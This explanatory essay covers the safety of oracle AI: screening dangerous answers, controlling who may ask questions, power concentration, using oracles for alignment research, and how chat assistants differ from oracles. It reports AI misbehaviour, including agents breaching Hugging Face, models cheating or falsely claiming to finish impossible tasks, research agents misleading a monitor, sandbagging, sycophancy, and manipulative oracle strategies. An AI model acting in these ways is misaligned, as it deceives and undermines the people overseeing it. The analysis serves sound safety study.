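The simplest screen is to refuse all questions on certain topics. This takes little effort, and the operators can do it before the oracle produces an answer. But it would miss the question about wheat, and a ban on questions about dangerous diseases would also stop people from asking about vaccines.

One advantage of refusing a whole topic over screening more selectively is that the asker learns nothing about the answer from the refusal. If the operators withheld only dangerous answers, a government that asked whether a cheap weapon could work would learn from a refusal that the weapon could work. To prevent this, the operators also have to withhold a "no" whenever a "yes" would be dangerous.

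A reviewer can examine each answer before the questioner sees it and catch hazards that the question did not suggest, but this requires enough expertise to recognize them. People with that expertise are often also the most able to use a dangerous answer, and each added reviewer is another person who knows it. An automated reviewer would avoid this problem if it could be trusted to detect hazards.

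Operators can also release an answer in stages. If the oracle finds a flaw in widely used software, they can tell the developer first and publish the flaw once a fix is available. A plan to reduce malaria can start in a single district and stop if pollinators begin to die there. Staged release is less useful for a weapon that people can't defend against, or for a plan whose damage appears only after years or spreads beyond the trial area.

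### A check based on predicted harm

Bengio and colleagues propose a check in which the predictor itself acts as the automatic reader. The check withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too large a factor. No person has to read an answer to judge it, so no one sees the answers that the check rejects. The check can also help when someone requests a dangerous method in pieces. The last piece may be harmless alone, but the check can take into account that the person already has the others.

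The designers have to say what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues let them describe it in ordinary language, and the predictor is meant to consider several interpretations, so that an answer that would be harmful under one of them gets a higher risk estimate. The estimate still depends on what the predictor can infer from its data, and for a completely new idea hazard, there may be little evidence about what people would do with the idea.

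The check also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. If the designers define the harm as deliberate misuse of a poison, the check might withhold information that a doctor needs to treat a poisoned patient. The patient's death would not count against withholding, because it isn't part of the defined harm. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separately chosen threshold.

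As one remedy for small risks that add up over many answers, Bengio and colleagues mention dividing a total risk allowance among the answers. Suppose 1,000 answers together may at most double the odds of harm, and their effects on the odds multiply. If the allowance is split equally, each answer may multiply the odds by at most the thousandth root of 2, or about 1.0007. The predictor would then have to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 1.0007 in a million, which probably requires more precision than any realistic estimate has. Operators could instead let a few valuable answers use most of the allowance and stop the system from answering when it runs out.

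### Whether a program can recognize every harm

No screening program can be right in every case, according to a proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can solve it for all programs. The proof then has four steps.

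1. Assume that a program called Harm can always tell whether running another program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* finishes, so Harm's verdict on it also reveals whether *T* finishes.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T*, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

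Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, but their definition of containment requires a screen that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A screen that may refuse harmless programs can avoid the contradiction. For example, it could search for up to an hour for a proof that a program is harmless and refuse the program if it finds none. If its proofs are sound, it never approves a harmful program. The theorem implies only that it will also refuse some harmless programs, because otherwise it would be Harm, the program the theorem proves impossible.

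The drawback of this caution is that the screen may reject useful programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues expect the loss to be very large. Engineers can prove the safety of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that such methods can't cover a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change. Their objection is strongest for an AI that acts on the world directly. An oracle's operators can choose to release only simple answers, such as a melting point, which can't run forever as a program might.

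For a screen that checks written plans, predicting what people will do with a plan is probably a bigger difficulty than undecidability. The screen could get this prediction wrong even if the halting problem had a solution. The proof also makes the favourable assumption that somebody has already defined harm precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of computer programs without any proof of safety and are still confident in practice that these won't cause a catastrophe, but they doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence.

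### How much present systems help with dangerous biology

How strict a screen should be depends partly on how much an AI's answers add to what people could do without it. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

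If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the difference of 1.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped novices finish the work, but its results are also consistent with the models nearly doubling the success rate. More than nine in ten people failed in both groups, so a lack of practical skill may have limited them more than a lack of information.

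The trial used models from mid-2025, and later systems are much more capable. Its result is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with a 2026 model, and even weaker evidence of what one could do with a superintelligent oracle. It also doesn't show how much a model would help someone who already has laboratory skills.

A model might help skilled users more than novices. A well-resourced group can hire people with the practical skills that novices lack, so missing information could be a larger share of its remaining obstacles. If skilled users gain the most, operators may need to screen answers to specialized questions that look like ordinary research. Unless operators can reliably tell who is asking, refusing these questions would also deny help to scientists developing treatments.

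## Deciding who may put questions to the oracle

An answer that is harmless when everyone knows it can give great power to the only person who knows it. For example, a trader who learns next month's price of wheat before anyone else can profit at other traders' expense. Whoever controls access to an oracle therefore has power, even if the questions and answers pass every check on their content.

Armstrong thinks one advantage of an oracle is that people with opposed values could agree on what makes it safe. He writes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter for the design. But if that is true, the oracle would be equally useful to either man.

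### What an owner could gain

Trading is the simplest way to profit from answers. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if some event happens, and the oracle is right about 60 percent of such contracts. The owner bets a fifth of their money each time, so a win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. After 250 bets with 150 wins, the owner has

1.2¹⁵⁰ × 0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 153

times the original sum. A million dollars would become about 150 million, if other traders kept selling at 50 cents. In practice, large purchases would push the price towards 60 cents, where the advantage disappears.

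In weapons research, an oracle can save its owner from paying for failures. If a government has 20 possible lines of research and only one will work, trying them one at a time takes 10.5 attempts on average. An oracle that names the right one avoids an average of 9.5 failed programmes with an answer of less than 5 bits. An intelligence agency could ask what a rival's shipping records and job advertisements reveal about its plans. A ruling party could ask which concession would split the opposition.

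These gains can reinforce one another. Trading profits can pay for weapons research, and good intelligence can show how far behind a rival is. Together they might give the owner a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can catch up or resist.

### From an answer to a working weapon

Suppose a government wants to find a rival's missile submarines, which deter an attack only while they stay hidden. The oracle supplies a design for a satellite sensor that can detect them. The government still has to build the sensor and launch it into orbit.

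1. Physicists test the sensor on the government's own submarines.
2. Officials find the money, and contractors build 40 satellites.
3. Launch crews put the satellites into orbit, where the rival can see them.
4. Analysts turn the measurements into positions.
5. Leaders decide to threaten or attack the rival, and officers carry out the order.

The oracle may have saved decades of research, but only a state with factories, rockets and armed forces can use the design. A small company with the same answer could do little except sell it. An oracle is therefore most useful to those who already have substantial resources.

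The people involved can also refuse to help, or they can tell others what is happening. If the project depends on 100 people and each has an independent 3 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. But the government could ask the oracle how to divide the work so that only ten people understand its purpose, which would raise the chance of keeping the secret to 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. The real chances are not independent, since a war scare might persuade nearly everyone to cooperate and one leak might encourage others.

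### How much protection refusal gives

This need for cooperation is the main reason to think an oracle concentrates less power than an agent. An agent's owner can order it to build and operate the satellites, while an oracle's owner has to persuade, pay or deceive people at each step.

The protection shrinks as other machines become able to act on the oracle's answers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people seizing power have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems capable of replacing soldiers and officials could remove this check. An oracle combined with such systems would give its owner much the same power as an agent would, even if the oracle only answered questions.

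How close this is depends on the task. Trading software can already buy what the oracle recommends, so hardly anyone has a chance to refuse. Breaking into computers also takes fewer people than it did. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI went rogue and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The breach shows that software can carry out an intrusion without a willing human hacker. It also shows that agents may do things their owner doesn't want, which is a reason to keep people involved. Building and launching 40 satellites still takes a large workforce, so refusal remains a real obstacle.

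Refusal is also no safeguard when the people who could refuse approve of the plan. If most of a country's officers want to disarm the rival, their freedom to say no protects at most their own leaders' opponents at home.

### The race to be first

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that the first group to build an oracle would hold immense power, and that groups willing to cut corners on safety are more likely to be first. A small model shows when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

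Suppose two equally able groups are competing to build an oracle. A careful group's oracle would be safe, but a careless rival would finish first. A careless group that finishes first has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each group values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe success at *v*.

- If the rival is careless, care is worth 0.8*v*, because the rival wins. Carelessness gives each group an even chance of winning, and is worth 0.8 × (1 + *v*)/2. This is higher whenever *v* is below 1.
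- If the rival is careful, care is worth (1 + *v*)/2 and carelessness is worth 0.8. Care is better if *v* is above 0.6.

Two groups that dread each other's success will therefore skimp on precautions whatever the other does. If they find each other's success tolerable, both may take precautions, provided each can check that the other is doing so. An owner can raise *v* by giving the rival a share of the answers or a veto over the questions, but only if the rival believes the offer will last.

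Many of the safeguards for oracles put a developer at a disadvantage in a race. Erasures hide some answers, and an oracle that settles each question before taking the next can't answer many. A competitor who drops these rules gets more answers the same day, and one who connects the oracle to agents can use the answers sooner. The shared standards Armstrong describes could reduce this pressure, since rivals who agree on what a safe oracle is could build one together, though they would still have to agree on what to ask it.

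### Five ways to control access

A single developer can refuse questions from criminals, but somebody else would have to stop the developer's own managers from misusing the oracle. If a government owns the oracle, courts and a legislature may restrain misuse they know about, though military secrecy can hide it from them. A government also needs less help to act on an answer, because it already controls the police and the army.

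Under joint control, the oracle runs only when several parties approve a question. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that any three unlock the oracle, while two reveal nothing about the key. The parties must also guard the hardware together, because anyone who copies the unlocked oracle can question it without the others' approval.

The more approvals a question needs, the more useful work the parties lose. Suppose each of five parties independently approves 90 percent of harmless questions and 10 percent of harmful ones.

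| Approvals needed | Harmless questions approved | Harmful questions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99 percent | 0.9 percent |
| All five | 59 percent | 0.001 percent |

Rival governments might also veto any question whose answer could help one of them more than the others. Such vetoes would block the submarine question, but perhaps also research on a new fuel. Joint control suits questions where the parties share an interest, such as how to stop an epidemic. It does little to protect people outside the group, because all five parties might agree to act against them.

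A public log lets outsiders see what the owner asks. A bank that wants to keep a question private for a year can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it now and the text later, and anyone can check that the two match. But outsiders also need to know the log is complete, because an owner could put the worst questions to a second, unlogged copy of the oracle. Someone also has to read the log. At one minute per question, reading 10,000 questions a day would take 21 people working eight hours each.

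AI can help with the reading, though it makes mistakes. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

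Open access removes some advantages by sharing them. If every trader receives the same forecast, the price adjusts and nobody can profit from it for long. But sharing doesn't neutralise methods of attack that are easier to carry out than to defend against, since one malicious user among millions may be enough to cause harm. Open access also leaves large differences in power, because few people can build a satellite even if everyone can get the design.

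| Arrangement | Protection against misuse | Concentration of power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer | Good against outsiders, poor against managers | High | Fast |
| Government | Depends on courts and legislators knowing what it asks | Highest | Fast in secret, slower under review |
| Joint control | Good unless enough parties collude | Lower among the parties, still high towards outsiders | Slow |
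| Public log | Deters misuse but doesn't block it | Depends on who owns the oracle | Fast |
| Open access | Poor | Lowest | Fast |

Applying one rule to all questions would be wasteful. An oracle's owners could open earthquake forecasts to everyone, log commercial questions and require joint approval for anything with a military use. The hard part would be deciding which group a question belongs to, since a better satellite sensor could be used both for military surveillance and for tracking fishing boats.

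### Access and oversight in 2026

AI companies in 2026 mostly use the first arrangement. They restrict their most capable cyber models to selected users, which keeps these tools from many criminals and gives defenders time to repair software. But the company chooses the users, and its own staff keep access. In June, the US president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A review tied to public release would not cover an oracle that its owner kept for private use.

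Outside evaluators could see more if they worked inside the company. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions, which serves some of the purpose of a public log.

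Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offices, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish.

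OpenAI announced a narrower programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls placed on them. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

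OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Apollo may also explain publicly the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their projects but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

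The difference in access matters a great deal for detecting misuse by an owner. Someone who examines training runs may discover that a model deceives its developers, but is unlikely to learn that managers are asking it how to weaken a competitor or influence an election. That would come to light in internal messages and unplanned conversations with employees. Even METR's access at Anthropic falls short of joint control, in which another party can block a question before the oracle answers it.

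The White House accord of 29 September, which six large technology companies signed, relies on inspection too. It commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and enforces fixes. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The controls are meant to catch models that hack or reach systems in unintended ways, and none of the four commitments limits what a company may ask its own models.

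CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then.

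## Using an oracle to build a safer successor

Controls on who may question an oracle have to hold for as long as anyone uses it. Its owners could shorten that period by asking it mainly how to make less restricted AI systems safe, and then retiring it. These questions belong to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Using a limited system to help build a better one is a form of bootstrapping.

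Restrictions on oracles may not last. People never see some of a counterfactual oracle's answers, and a low-bandwidth oracle can't write a plan, so somebody will eventually want a system without these limits. An oracle used to build a safer successor only has to be useful before then.

### Predicting a research forum

Wei Dai's entry in *Contest* asks a counterfactual oracle for research that people would otherwise have had to do themselves.

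1. A laboratory chooses a forum where researchers publish alignment work, a future period such as the next month, and a number of posts, *n*.
2. The oracle writes the *n* posts that it expects readers to rate highest in that period if nobody sees its answer.
3. If an erasure hides the answer, the researchers work as usual. At the end of the month, a program compares the hidden posts with the *n* top-rated real ones and rewards the oracle for similarity.
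4. If there is no erasure, the researchers read the predicted posts immediately.

Wei Dai thought this could greatly speed up safety research and would be safe because the posts would resemble what people would have written anyway. He noted that the oracle might find text that fools the comparison program, in which case the laboratory would need a simpler measure of similarity. Another commenter asked what would happen if a different AI wrote some of the forum's posts to manipulate people. Wei Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team.

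The oracle will reproduce the researchers' mistakes, but its training does not favour new ones that are especially convincing.

### How much time the forum would save

Suppose a laboratory expects a rival to finish an unrestricted superintelligence in 24 months, and believes that making such a system safe would take 60 months of research at the forum's normal pace. At the start of each month, the laboratory asks the oracle to predict one month of the forum's posts. To avoid the relay flaw, it waits until the period covered by each prediction has ended before consulting the oracle again.

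The researchers spend the first week of each month reading and testing the predicted posts, and the other three weeks on new work. Each calendar month therefore yields

1 + 0.75 = 1.75 months of research.

After 24 months they have 42 of the 60 months of research they need. Reaching 60 would take about 34 months. Even if reading took no time, the rule against overlapping predictions would limit this schedule to twice the normal pace of research.

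The laboratory could get more from each answer by promising to enlarge the team whenever an erasure occurs. Suppose it promised to hire 200 extra researchers for that month at $20,000 each. If erasures occurred 1 percent of the time, this would cost an average of $40,000 a month. The oracle would then predict the larger team's best work. If that work were worth three months of ordinary research and took two weeks to read, each month would yield 3.5 months of research, and the laboratory would reach 60 months of research in about 17 months.

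This schedule depends on 200 suitable people being available, and alignment is a young field with few experts. Some research also has to happen in sequence, however many people work on it. The oracle would already have to be good at the task, because 24 questions, each with a 1 percent chance of erasure, would probably produce no graded answers.

### Answering a question with help on its parts

Hubinger's entry tries to go beyond what people could do unaided. In an erasure, a person answers the question and may ask the oracle about anything except that question itself. Let *M*(*Q*) be the oracle's hidden answer to question *Q*, and let *H*(*Q* | *M*) be the person's answer with the oracle's help. An automatic measure *d* gives the distance between two answers, and the oracle's loss is

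*L* = *d*(*H*(*Q* | *M*), *M*(*Q*)).

A person answers a question by asking the oracle sub-questions, and the oracle learns to give the same answer directly. Its answers to sub-questions then improve, so the person can use them to answer harder questions, and the oracle learns to predict those answers too. Researchers call this process amplification.

Suppose a question splits into ten parts, each of those splits into ten more, and each of those splits into ten again. A complete answer takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 steps. If each step takes a person an hour, an oracle that has learned all the levels can supply the result of 1,111 hours of work, while the person in an erasure still works for only one hour.

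Wei Dai worried that the oracle could word its answers to the sub-questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict, since the person reads them before answering the main question. For example, if asked whether a safety plan has a gap, the oracle might steer the person towards a stock conclusion.

Christiano replied that each run of the oracle is rewarded only for its own question, so a run that answers a sub-question gains nothing when the main answer becomes predictable. If the runs did care about one another's rewards, he argued, even asking ordinary questions in sequence would be dangerous, because the first answer could make the second question easier. Wei Dai still saw a difference between the two cases. If each run wanted to do well on a fixed set of questions, influencing a later question would not improve its score on any given question in the set, but influencing the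 answers to sub-questions could.

Christiano preferred to ask which system training would find, as in the discussion of myopia. Armstrong gave Hubinger $50 for the proposal and Christiano $50 for his criticism, according to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*.

Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when erasures hide the answers to all the sub-questions as well. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to work through the entire tree themselves, which would take all 1,111 hours in the example. Such cases would also be extremely rare, because with one question, ten sub-questions and a 1 percent chance of erasing each answer, all eleven would be hidden about once in 10²² attempts.

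Another commenter described a failure that Christiano's reply doesn't cover. The oracle could answer every question with the same persuasive text, which includes an instruction to repeat that text as one's own answer. A person who reads it in reply to a sub-question repeats it, so the hidden answer to the main question matches the oracle's answer perfectly. Once the other runs answer this way, a run that optimizes only for its own question does best by predicting the same text. Training would still have to reach this state, and questions that people answer without help would pull the oracle away from it, so a designer could include many such questions among those graded.

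### Choosing an objection to a safety plan

William_S's entry uses a low-bandwidth oracle to criticize a plan that people have written. The people list possible lines of thought about the plan, such as open questions and ways it might fail. The oracle picks one, and the people draw another at random. They spend a fixed time on both and then judge which was more useful, giving great weight to a line that exposes a fatal problem. The oracle gets its reward if they judge its pick more useful.

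Suppose there are 32 lines of thought, each takes a week to investigate, and one would reveal a fatal flaw. Researchers who investigate them in random order find the flaw in 16.5 weeks on average. With a good oracle, they find it in two weeks, including one spent on a randomly chosen line.

This proposal requires relatively little of the judges, because recognizing a flaw is often easier than finding it. The oracle also cannot add anything to the plan. But it can't point to a flaw that nobody put on the list, and researchers who investigate its pick and find nothing wrong may become too confident in the plan.

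### Asking for research from a world with less AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers using a system that only predicts text. People condition the system by giving it an observation, such as the title and source of a report, and it predicts what would follow. The prediction depends heavily on how the observation is worded. In an example from the paper, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" led GPT-3.5 to write that no single solution existed. Labelling the text as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center led it to produce an apparent attempt at one.

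A more capable predictor might attribute a complete solution to a hostile AI, as with other very ambitious requests. The paper therefore concludes that asking for future research is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to appear, but fails if they are likely, which is when people need the method most.

The paper's main remedy is to describe a world in which AI progress has stopped but safety research continues. The cause could be a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, or a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to work for a long time without a new AI appearing.

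The description should be no more specific than necessary. Each added detail makes the human explanation less likely, while a hostile AI that already exists in secret could fake the details. Suppose such an AI would be the author in 5 percent of the cases that match a short description. If people add details that only one in a hundred of the human-authored cases would have, and the AI fakes them every time, its share rises to about 84 percent.

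Users can also describe a world where developers have agreed on a relatively safe way to build AI, so that any AI author is more likely to be trustworthy. They can start with a smaller request, such as how to condition predictors safely, because humans are more likely to have solved that. They can then make their requests gradually harder and stop when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more than the system can deliver adds risk but no benefit.

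### Whether people can judge the advice

All four proposals eventually require people to accept or reject an idea. Alignment ideas are unusually hard to verify because the crucial question is how a powerful system behaves when it is free to do serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely test this directly. Researchers have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much these reveal about the real system. The paper argues that people's judgment on such tasks is systematically flawed.

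Training on human approval would make this worse, because it would leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. An oracle that predicts a forum avoids selecting for those errors.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or mathematics. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work in other sciences. He is less confident about conceptual work, such as an argument that a future system will be safe, which people can judge only by thinking and debating.

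To address this difficulty, he proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with an AI's help. They could also test whether debates lead an uninformed judge to a known truth. This order is sensible, but a method that catches planted mistakes may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

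A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that effort alone can close the gap. Developers can tell from objective results such as revenue whether AI is becoming more capable, and they can try again after a failure, but safety researchers may not be able to do either.

### Errors that pass into the successor

Bad advice from an oracle does more damage when people build it into the next system. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which one generation of AI agents helps people estimate the chance that the next is secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the new generation, which then helps them assess the one after that. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage the research, because a mistaken assessment can look convincing.

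If each of ten transitions has an independent 5 percent chance of passing on a serious undetected flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Using an oracle once and then retiring it would involve a single transition, but that transition would have to cover a much larger jump in capability, so its risk would probably be well above 5 percent.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every finding in it is correct, because the findings may share an assumption. If five tests all depend on the successor behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, and it doesn't, an unsafe successor could pass all five. A sixth test from the same oracle would not help if it relied on the same assumption.

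Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can catch these cases easily because they know the tasks are impossible, but they would not know whether an open problem in alignment could be solved.

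### Whether a useful oracle would already be dangerous

An oracle that can solve a problem human researchers have not solved might also be able to get around the precautions meant to contain it. Carlsmith replies that the first helper only needs to match the best human researchers, though it could work faster and in many copies. He argues that building such a helper safely is no harder than building a safe superintelligence. He also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of this research, which suggests that useful helpers will exist for some time before humans lose control.

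Carlsmith adds that a helper may not need long-term goals, even though the research has a long-term purpose. It could complete a series of short tasks, as a myopic oracle does. This is a good reason to prefer oracles for the work if short tasks are enough.

A helper with hidden goals could also hold back its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic considers sandbagging and deliberate sabotage worth addressing soon, because the first systems able to automate much of AI research would also take on the first important safety projects. A myopic oracle that predicts forum posts would lose reward by withholding a good one. If training instead produced an oracle with long-term goals, it could withhold a good post and people might not notice, since they don't know what the best post would have been.

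### Automated researchers in 2026

Developers already use AI for alignment research, but mostly as agents that write code and run experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and inventing unsupported claims. For each failure, five agents iterated in parallel for up to 48 hours.

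1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitor checks the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions as training data.
3. The agent trains a small language model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent uses the result to choose its next method.

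The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. It is a geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

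Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

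The paper acknowledges that the contest was unequal. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the method is.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest existing test of using one system to make a more capable successor safer. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

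### What an oracle could add to experiments

An oracle in this setting would propose a training method and stop. People would write the code, run the experiment and return with another question. This would prevent some of the behaviour that Chen and colleagues found in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, while others imitated the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

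An oracle would also lack the agents' main advantage, quick feedback. The human researchers were in a similar position, since each gave one answer and never saw the result. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, the agents did about as well as when they chose their own starting points. The first suggestion mattered little because the agents could soon improve on it. A superintelligent oracle might make a much better first suggestion, but it would save little time on problems where experiments are this quick. Trying 32 methods at 30 minutes each takes 16 hours on one processor.

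The saving would be far larger if each experiment took two weeks, because trying all 32 in turn would take 64 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, and they suggest training a forecaster to predict which methods will work before anyone runs them. A low-bandwidth oracle could do this by choosing from a list of methods that people had already judged safe to try, and the result of the experiment would then be used to grade its choice.

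## How language model assistants compare with the oracle proposals

Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT resemble oracles in that a user types a question, the system returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. But their developers did not follow the oracle designs, and the assistants differ from those designs at almost every step.

| Design step | Oracle proposals | Typical assistant in 2026 |
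|---|---|---|
| Objective | Accurate answers to well-specified questions | Predicting text, then earning high ratings and completing tasks |
| Training signal | A score for unread answers, or for choices from a short list | Existing text, people's ratings and automatic checks |
| Readers' reactions in training | None for a counterfactual oracle; limited by the list for a low-bandwidth one | None in pretraining; a direct source of reward afterwards |
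| Length of answers | A few bits, or longer if a grader can score them unread | Up to many pages, which people read at once |
| Memory across episodes | Reset after every episode | Same parameters until the next update, but some products save information about users |
| Checkability | A certificate where one exists | Tests or proofs for some code and mathematics, but not for most advice |
| Limits on questions | Only types that people have approved | Almost anything except certain dangerous topics |
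| Access and tools | Controlled access; people carry out any action | Mostly open to the public, with some cyber models restricted; search, code and other tools |

### Pretraining resembles an erasure

In the first stage, called pretraining, a developer shows the model the beginning of an existing document. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives probability *p* to the token that follows in the document, its loss is −log *p*.

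In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the multiplication 347 × 28 to show why predicting text teaches a model more than grammar. If a document works out this product, a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct result, 9,716, has a loss of about 0.11, while one that assigns it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. To predict worked solutions well, a model has to learn how to multiply.

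This loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so the model minimizes its expected loss by giving honest probabilities, provided its prediction can't influence the outcome. Pretraining meets this condition because the author finished the document beforehand. In the notation used for the counterfactual oracle, E(*F* | *o*) = E(*F*) for every prediction *o*. The model also can't make later text easier to predict, because the developer supplies the author's words, not the model's earlier predictions, as the context for each token.

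Pretraining therefore has the main benefit of an erasure without the cost, because it scores every token and deprives nobody of an answer.

A language model is trained to predict what people wrote, which may be false. If 70 percent of the writers who mention a myth repeat it as fact, the model scores best by predicting a 70 percent chance that the next writer to mention it will do the same. Bengio and colleagues propose recording such text as "someone claimed *x*", with its source and date, and reserving plain statements of *x* for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. People could then ask how likely *x* is to be true instead of how likely a writer is to assert it. They also warn that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, even though nothing in pretraining rewards it for influencing anyone.

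The separation between answers and targets holds only within one training run. People publish what assistants write, and developers may train later models on it. Marks and colleagues report that text about earlier chatbots appears to affect how current assistants behave. Gradient descent doesn't reward a model for influencing later training data, but a phrase or habit that spreads widely can still pass to the next model.

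### Training on ratings does the reverse

A pretrained model continues documents, so developers train it further to respond helpfully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses that people or other models wrote. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, using ratings that combine several signals, including whether a response is correct and safe and whether users like it.

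A counterfactual oracle's reward is *I*ᴱ × *S*(*F*, *o*), which is zero unless an erasure hides the answer. If *U*(*o*) is a user's rating of the answer, a reward based on such ratings is

(1 − *I*ᴱ) × *U*(*o*),

which is zero unless somebody reads it. The answer affects the reader and the reader determines the reward, so both arrows in the causal diagram are present. Developers often use a learned model of people's judgments to rate answers during training. Nobody then has to read each answer, but training still favours answers for the effect they would have on a reader.

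In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. The new version endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

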